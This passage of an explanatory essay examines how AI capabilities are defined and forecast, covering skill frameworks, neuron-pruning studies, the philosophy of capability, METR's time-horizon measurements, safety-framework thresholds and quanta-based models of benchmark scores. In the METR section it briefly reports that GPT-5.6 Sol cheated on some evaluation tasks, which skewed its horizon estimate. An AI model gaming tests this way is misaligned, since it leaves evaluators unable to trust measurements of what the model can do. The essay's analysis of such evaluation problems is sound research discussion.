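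Even if models learned tasks in the same order, that order wouldn't be enough to divide the tasks into capabilities. With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, some unrelated tasks are bound to be learned at the same checkpoint. A model can also learn different items of one task at different times, as Baherwani and colleagues found with copying.

### Similar vectors and similar learning curves

Liu and colleagues therefore also looked at how models represent the tasks internally. For each task, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and averaged it over the prompts it answered correctly. The result is a function vector, a list of numbers that roughly characterises how the model handles the task. They measured the similarity of two tasks as

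similarity = e^(−‖v₁ − v₂‖² / 2σ²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as they get further apart. They then held out each composite in turn and predicted its learning curve from the other tasks' curves, using a regression based on these similarities.

Across 26 composites, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is the square of a correlation, so a predicted curve can score well even when it is much too high or too low. Most curves also rise during training, which makes them correlate anyway. The average error, about 11 percentage points of accuracy, is easier to interpret.

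When the regression could use only simple tasks, the average error rose to 24 points. On the largest model, the error grew from 10 points to 24, even though R² improved slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues conclude that composites share something that their parts lack. It might be the ability to carry out one operation on the result of another, in which case turning "run" into "RUNNING" would require three capabilities rather than two. But the full set of tasks also contains tasks closely related to each composite, so the regression could predict the curve for translating French into English capitals from the curve for the same translation into lower case.

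This is fairly good evidence that tasks with similar mechanisms tend to improve together. It is less useful for forecasting, because researchers can compute a function vector only once the model gets some answers right.

### When training on one skill helps another

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, define a skill by its effect on learning. If training a model on some examples from a set lowers its loss, on average, on the rest, the whole set counts as data for a skill.

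The definition is deliberately flexible, covering both writing questions in Spanish about certain Wikipedia articles and predicting the text of tax court rulings. But it doesn't ensure that a skill is a single capability. A mixture of Spanish questions and chess games would presumably qualify too, since training on half of the mixture should help with the other half.

To find out how skills relate, Chen and colleagues draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model can learn B from an even mixture of A and B with no more data in total than it would need from B alone. If B alone takes 1,000 examples, then 500 examples of each skill have to be enough. The test is demanding because half the mixture isn't about B.

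The number of arrows depends on how one divides the data. Chen and colleagues tried three collections:

- Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, divided by type of instruction, had 97.4 per cent of the possible arrows;
- Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, divided by category of task, had 42.7 per cent;
- the Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts, divided by source, had 3.9 per cent.

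If we divide a dataset at random, every group should help with every other, so the Alpaca groups may be little more than arbitrary pieces of one skill. The legal sources look much more like separate skills. Chen and colleagues are most interested in the middle case, where some skills help others and the order of training can matter. They also estimated the arrows on a 125-million-parameter model and used them to choose training data for a 1.3-billion-parameter one, so some of these relations seem to hold across model sizes.

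An arrow doesn't mean that one skill is part of the other. A model learning to add three-digit numbers needed 32 per cent fewer training steps to predict the ones digit if it also practised the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens column. The two tasks may share a step, such as reading the digits or finding the right column. Arrows can also run in only one direction. If A helps with B but not the reverse, A may be a prerequisite for B, and calling them a single capability would hide that.

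Chen and colleagues also checked whether the timing of learning could reveal skills they had built into a puzzle. Each statement in the puzzle sets a variable equal to another or to its opposite, and the task is to follow the chain of statements to find the value of one variable. Finding the variable at each of the chain's five positions counts as a separate skill. Grouping examples by how their losses changed over ten training runs identified the right skill 61 per cent of the time. Grouping them by how similarly language models represent the text never did better than 39 per cent. The timing test and the training test therefore partly agree, but the timing test still got the skill wrong for about two in five examples.

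### Removing a skill or supplying its parts

A developer who wants a model that can write code but has no knowledge of pathogens needs to know whether skills can be separated. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies this with a new version of the parity dataset from the work on quanta. In each of four basic subtasks, the model computes the parity of four particular bits, and in a composite subtask it computes the parity of all 16.

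Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a composite subtask together with the basic subtasks it combines, and 27 learned the composite. Those 27 typically needed fewer than 200 million examples, of which only a fifth were composite. When 40 networks were trained on the composite alone, none learned it within two billion examples. Training on the basic subtasks therefore makes the composite much easier to learn, but the composite is a separate capability, since 13 networks failed to learn it even with the basic subtasks in the data. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and are unsure how often real tasks behave this way.

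To try removing a skill, they then trained networks on two families of subtasks that used entirely different input bits, and deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family's composite. After they had deleted as many as they could without permanently damaging that composite, a little further training often restored some performance on the other family's composite. In some networks, though, the other composite was permanently lost. The result varied with the random seed, so a removal test can give different counts of capabilities for two networks trained on the same tasks.

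More training could separate the skills. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the composite they wanted to keep, with a penalty equal to a constant times

R = Σ_g √(Σ_(i in g) θ_i²)

Here g is the group of parameters θ_i that belong to one neuron. The penalty encourages training to reduce all of a neuron's parameters to zero together, which takes that neuron out of use. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the composite they wanted, and they could no longer recover the other one. The two skills had been spread over many of the same neurons, but neither needed the other. A removal test that deletes neurons from an ordinary network could easily make two such skills look like a single capability.

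Michaud and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They deleted some of its neurons and retrained it on Python code. With enough retraining, deleting the neurons that seemed least important for Python worked no better than deleting neurons at random. Python skill is evidently not confined to a set of neurons that their method can find, though they acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might do better. They also did not test the smaller models on anything besides Python, so the experiment can't show whether Python skill is separable from the model's other skills.

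They regard the wider question as open. If a model is good at many things because it has many specialised circuits, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want to a smaller model. If the larger model instead relies on a single general algorithm, a narrow model might never be as good.

Another approach is to supply the parts that a model might be missing. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) divides ten image or video tasks into 46 steps and gives models the correct answers to the earlier steps. If a model then succeeds, it probably already had the final capability and was failing at an earlier step.

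Across 12 models, this help raised the average score on steps that require reasoning from 0.41 to 0.72, removing 54 per cent of the errors. It removed 25 to 28 per cent of the errors on steps that involve space or time. Much of the trouble with reasoning, which had looked like the models' weakest area, came from earlier steps.

Hu and colleagues also supplied wrong answers, which improved the reasoning scores of 10 of the 12 models. Some of the benefit of correct answers may therefore come from showing the model how to divide up the problem. The test also relies on a person's list of the steps, which may not match how the model gets its answer.

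### What it means to have a capability

One traditional view in philosophy is that being able to do something means that you would succeed if you tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models without assuming that models have intentions. They count a model as "trying" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output.

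On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each token of the answer.

Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but not because it is adding. To check, the user can change 23 to 24 and see that the answer is still 57. If a model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. Harding and Sharadin propose discarding the answers that fail this kind of test and checking whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

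Memorised answers aren't evidence of a general capability. A refusal isn't evidence that a model lacks a capability, because training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly makes it try less often. Comparing two models with the same prompt is also unfair if they do their best with different ones. A forecaster who tests models with a single prompt may therefore date a capability's emergence too late. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a change to the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

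Harding and Sharadin also argue that a benchmark can't define a capability. Most capabilities have no benchmark, and even a good one may use different questions or marking rules from those that matter when people use the model.

None of this settles how to count capabilities, because someone must choose X before applying their test. We could ask whether a model can add, add two-digit numbers, or add numbers that end in 7. A good model passes all three tests, but the analysis gives us no way to decide whether it has one capability or three. *The Master Key Hypothesis* doesn't settle this either, because it defines a capability relative to a chosen range of questions and prompts.

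The behavioural test also can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same answers under all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept this and suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model. Doing so could show whether two models reach the same answers in different ways, but it brings back the problem of counting circuits.

A similar problem is deciding whether a change to a prompt is only a change of wording. Suppose a model can add 23 and 34 in digits but not in words. We could treat writing the numbers out as a change of wording and conclude that the model is unreliable at addition, or treat it as a change of task and conclude that the model has one capability and lacks another. Harding and Sharadin would consider only the changes that could occur when the model is used. So if the same model ran a bookkeeping program that receives only digits and a phone assistant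 that receives numbers in words, we would have reason to list its capabilities differently in each case.

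## Why toy models and forecasters predict different things

A researcher who builds an artificial dataset decides what counts as one capability, so they don't have to ask whether sums in digits and sums in words are one or two. For multitask sparse parity, Michaud and colleagues chose three task bits for each of 500 subtasks before training began, so the dataset had 500 units by construction. A forecaster starts with something that already exists, such as an exam, a job that customers want done or a clause in a company's safety policy. Somebody else drew its boundaries, usually without thinking about how networks learn.

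| | Toy models | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| What they predict | When a network learns each subtask, and how fast the average loss falls | A benchmark score, the length of task a model can complete, or the crossing of a policy threshold |
| Who defines it | The researcher who writes the data generator | Test writers, users, companies and regulators |
| Horizontal axis | Training steps, examples or parameters | Usually training compute or release date |
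| What counts as success | The loss on a subtask drops to near zero | The score passes an agreed level, or people accept the work |
| Typical error | A wrong exponent or a wrong order of learning | A wrong date, or a right date for a test that turns out to measure something else |

At the exponent Michaud and colleagues mostly used, subtask 200 should need about 2.6 times as many examples as subtask 100. Anyone can check that prediction in an afternoon, but it has no calendar date and the task has no practical use. Even the researcher's list of units isn't quite final, since Minniti and colleagues found that a network may learn a combined task directly instead of building it from its parts. Forecasters make predictions that have dates and practical uses, but nobody can list what a model would have to learn for those predictions to come true.

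### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and has nothing to do with how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-curve, which we can write as

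P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, β sets the steepness, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If h, the 50 per cent horizon, is 40 hours and β is 0.7, the 80 per cent horizon is 5.5 hours and the 99 per cent horizon is a little over three minutes. METR reports the 50 and 80 per cent horizons but not the 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

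METR also had to define a single task. It uses a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task because each fix exposes a new problem. This definition is more careful than those of most benchmarks, but it identifies units of work rather than skills, so repairing a server and training an image classifier count the same if both take four hours.

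On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which might have suggested that it would succeed about half the time on each of these tasks. Many of them evidently need something that GPT-5 either has or lacks, and how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether GPT-5 has it.

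METR published a new task suite in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR needed longer tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old suite. Only 5 of that suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, though.

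A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks, the curve fitting and the rule for counting a success. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The rule for success can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these three estimates robust.

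Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and re-estimated the relation from 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

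Forecasters can tolerate some of this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, that large measurement error would move a forecast date by only about four months, which is fairly small.

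The gap is larger between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into time horizons at 80 per cent success. These horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one Google found. At METR's doubling rate, these gaps would close in about a year and a half, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations. The comparison is rough because the test horizons are reconstructions, not METR measurements. Naam also considers the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent were, a model would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

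*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews an actual forecast in these units, made that January, when the best measured model had a horizon of about 5 hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. A few weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The working week that Faisal reports for November is near Cotra's 80th percentile, although METR had changed the suite by then. Cotra correctly predicted that horizons would grow but underestimated how fast. The forecast did not depend on what the models would learn in order to manage the longer tasks.

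### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Some forecasts concern thresholds in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which tie precautions to what their models can do. Estimates of capability also inform judgements about risk. For instance, METR argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, citing a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend.

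The version of Anthropic's framework effective from July 2026 includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

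A great many skills could go into meeting those conditions. Somebody doing AI research has to:

- find earlier work and judge whether to trust it;
- think of an idea and design an experiment to test it;
- write the code and find the bugs in it;
- run the experiment and notice when something has gone wrong;
- decide what the result means and what to try next.

Every item on the list is a bundle of tasks. "Find the bugs" covers both reading an error message and suspecting that a good result is too good. The threshold doesn't specify which of these tasks AI must do, but a rough calculation suggests that it must do most of them. Using a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes the equivalent of a four- to ninefold speed-up in researchers' work. If AI did some parts of the job instantly and left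 the rest alone, a fourfold speed-up would require it to do the work that fills 75 per cent of researchers' time, and a ninefold one 89 per cent. If coding took up half the week, AI that excelled only at coding would not be enough.

This capability is also unusual because, unlike one defined by a threshold on a benchmark score, it depends on the company as much as on the model. The same model could double progress at a company with plenty of computing power for experiments and do much less at one without.

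Deciding whether a company has crossed the threshold takes more than one test. METR studied the question with access to Anthropic's internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate of progress, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well below and well above the threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has.

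### From quanta to a benchmark score

Toy models could in principle supply the missing list of skills. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items, all of which need quantum 10. For 50 of them that is enough, 30 also need quantum 100, and the other 20 need quantum 100 and quantum 1,000 as well. Suppose too that a network learns quanta in order of rank, and that it solves an item only when it has every quantum the item needs. An item then becomes solvable when the network learns the rarest of its quanta, and

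score(n) = percentage of items whose rarest required quantum has rank n or lower

where n is the number of quanta learned. A network with nine quanta scores 0. The tenth quantum takes it to 50, the hundredth to 80 and the thousandth to 100.

To plot this staircase on a forecaster's axis, we need to know how many more parameters or how much more data each step requires. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, n is proportional to the number of parameters, and to the amount of data raised to the power 1/(α + 1). If α = 0.3, a tenfold rise in rank requires 10 times the parameters or about 20 times the data (10^1.3). The last column of the table shows a second benchmark, in which the ranks of the items' rarest quanta are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000.

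| Quanta learned | Parameters, relative to the first row | Data, relative to the first row | Score on the first benchmark | Score on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 50 | 24 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| 300 | 30 | 83 | 80 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 398 | 100 | 100 |

The second benchmark's score rises in a straight line when parameters are plotted on a logarithmic axis, with one more item solved for each 5 per cent increase in parameters. Every item still goes from unsolved to solved in a single step. If more of the rarest quanta had ranks near 100, the line would bend into an S-curve.

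The first benchmark would mislead a forecaster badly, because its score doesn't change between the 10th quantum and the 99th, even though the excess loss falls by about half. A forecaster with models at 20 and 40 quanta would see a score of 50 per cent for both and might take it for a ceiling. A forecast of "no change" would also pass a test at twice the scale, which is as far as two of the published curve-fitting methods reviewed in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* had been tested. The survey suggests borrowing a stricter standard from other sciences, under which a power law counts as useful only if it extrapolates over at least two orders of magnitude. In this example, a test over that range would cover every step in the score.

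The translation needs three things that nobody yet has for a real benchmark. The first is a list of the quanta each item requires. Michaud and colleagues' clusters cover only tokens that a small model already predicts well, which leaves out many exam questions.

A forecast also needs to include how often each quantum is used. Michaud and colleagues estimate that their measured slope is uncertain by at least 0.2. If α in the example could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the last step of the staircase could require about 160 to 1,000 times as much data as the first.

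The forecast also depends on how quanta combine, and knowing every quantum and its frequency would leave it almost completely open without that rule. Suppose that each item involves five quanta with ranks drawn at random from the same logarithmic range, and that a network has learned the first 100 quanta, so it has any given one of the five with a probability of one half. If an item needs all five, the network solves about 3 per cent of the items. If any one is enough, because the five are alternative routes to the answer, it solves about 97 per cent.

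A forecaster could work backwards and rank each item by the size of the first model that solves it. But this rank is just the item's difficulty, as in item response theory, and items that every model fails get no rank.

### Breaking a capability into skills

*Foundational Challenges* describes a less ambitious programme that doesn't require indivisible quanta, citing theoretical and experimental work on capabilities composed of several skills. If a model needs every skill to succeed, its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances on each one, which can rise sharply for the same reason that exact-match scores on long answers do. Researchers call this multiplicative emergence. A forecaster who knew which skills a capability required, and could predict each of them, could then predict the capability. According to the survey, an accurate list of skills is unlikely to be available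 for many of the capabilities people care about. It leaves open how to find such a list, how to check it, and whether an approximate one would be enough.

Approximate lists of skills can mislead forecasters because the errors multiply. A forecaster who overestimates the success rate for each of ten skills by 5 per cent overestimates the capability by 63 per cent. Leaving a skill out is worse. If a model manages three skills 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, the forecast is about 50 per cent, but an overlooked fourth skill that it manages 10 per cent of the time would lower the real figure to about 5 per cent.

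The same formula can be used to check a list of skills. If extra training raises the third skill from 70 to 90 per cent and leaves the others alone, the capability should rise from about 50 to 65 per cent. If it doesn't change, either the skill isn't part of the capability or the skills don't combine by multiplication. A good fit to past scores would be weaker evidence for the list, since many lists can produce the same S-curve.

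Later work has carried out parts of the programme. Emmy Liu and colleagues predicted performance on composite tasks much less accurately when they used only the simple tasks. This fits the worry that a list of parts leaves out the skill of combining them, but it isn't a direct test, because they didn't multiply the success rates of each composite's own parts. Hu and colleagues supplied the answers to earlier steps, which helps locate where a model fails now but doesn't predict when it will succeed. In both studies, people wrote the list of parts by hand, for tasks much simpler than finding a flaw in an experiment.

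### Reinforcement learning, tools and long runs

Most toy models describe pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a fixed body of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

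In the quanta theory, the training text fixes how often each quantum is useful. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own practice material, so how much it learns depends on what it can already do. On a four-step task that gives a reward only for finishing, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about 62 times in 1,000 attempts. A model that gets each step right a tenth of the time succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A developer who tried the method only on small models might conclude that it doesn't work. *Foundational Challenges* points out that existing theories of scaling assume a data distribution that stays the same throughout training. Researchers have nevertheless reported scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so performance may be predictable there too, but the predictions would need a different theory.

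Developers also choose which tasks to train models on, and reinforcement learning suits some tasks better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Two skills that are equally common in text could therefore emerge at very different times. METR's new suite includes some tasks that call for judgement, and in one of these, models designed tests of AI for METR's staff to use. The staff found none of the tests useful, though Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,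 describes a similar result at Epoch AI. None of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on its own work tasks.

Tools change which skills a task requires. Suppose quantum 1,000 in the staircase is long multiplication, and somebody gives the network a calculator. If the network can already use one, the last 20 items now depend only on quanta 10 and 100, and a network with 100 quanta goes from 80 per cent to 100 without further training. METR first chooses and adjusts a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and manages its work, on a separate set of tasks. It then tests the model inside the scaffold, so it measures the combination of the two. A forecast for the model alone would have to leave the tools out, so it would not describe what people use.

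Long tasks also require skill at recovering from mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake at 1 per cent of its steps, and any unrepaired mistake is fatal, it finishes a 200-step task 13 per cent of the time when it repairs none of them. If it notices and repairs nine in ten, it finishes 82 per cent of the time, even though it makes mistakes just as often. The experiments behind the quanta theory don't test this skill, because a parity network gives one answer and stops. Researchers could build toy tasks with rewards, tools and repairs, and fix the units in advance as before. But they would have to choose how mistakes happen and how an agent finds them, and those choices might well determine the result.

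### Does it matter that the units differ?

Arguably, this difference doesn't matter, because explaining why a smooth average can hide sudden steps and predicting a date are separate tasks. An insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without a theory of cancer. In the worked example, a forecaster doesn't need to know what quantum 100 does, or even that quanta exist. Two benchmarks with no quanta in common give almost the same curve if their items' rarest quanta have similar ranks, so the curve depends almost entirely on the spread of difficulty. The stability of METR's doubling time under reanalysis supports this approach, and Cotra's forecast supports it less strongly.

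Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without knowing which skills each task requires, but only while models learn tasks in the same order. That order changes if a developer alters the training mixture, adds practice on tasks with checkable answers, or supplies a new tool. Predicting the effect then requires knowing which tasks depend on which skills. For example, a trend line shows a gap between models' performance on METR's tasks and on ordinary work, but it doesn't show whether models lack a single skill they will soon learn or many skills they won't learn soon.

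Toy modellers have their own reason to want a link between quanta and something people measure in large models. Without one, most of the theory's successful predictions will be about artificial data and average loss, and other theories can explain average loss too.

Toy modellers and forecasters may not need a complete list of skills. Howe's early warning for induction used one attention head and one sign in the model's behaviour. For a policy threshold, it might be enough to track the two or three skills that most limit a model, as long as somebody keeps checking that they are still the limiting ones. A fair test of whether listing skills improves forecasts would use a series of small models and a larger one trained on a different mixture of data. One team would forecast the larger model's scores from the trend alone, and another would use a list of skills and how often each is needed in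 the new mixture. If the trend forecasts were just as accurate, forecasters could reasonably ignore quanta and circuits.
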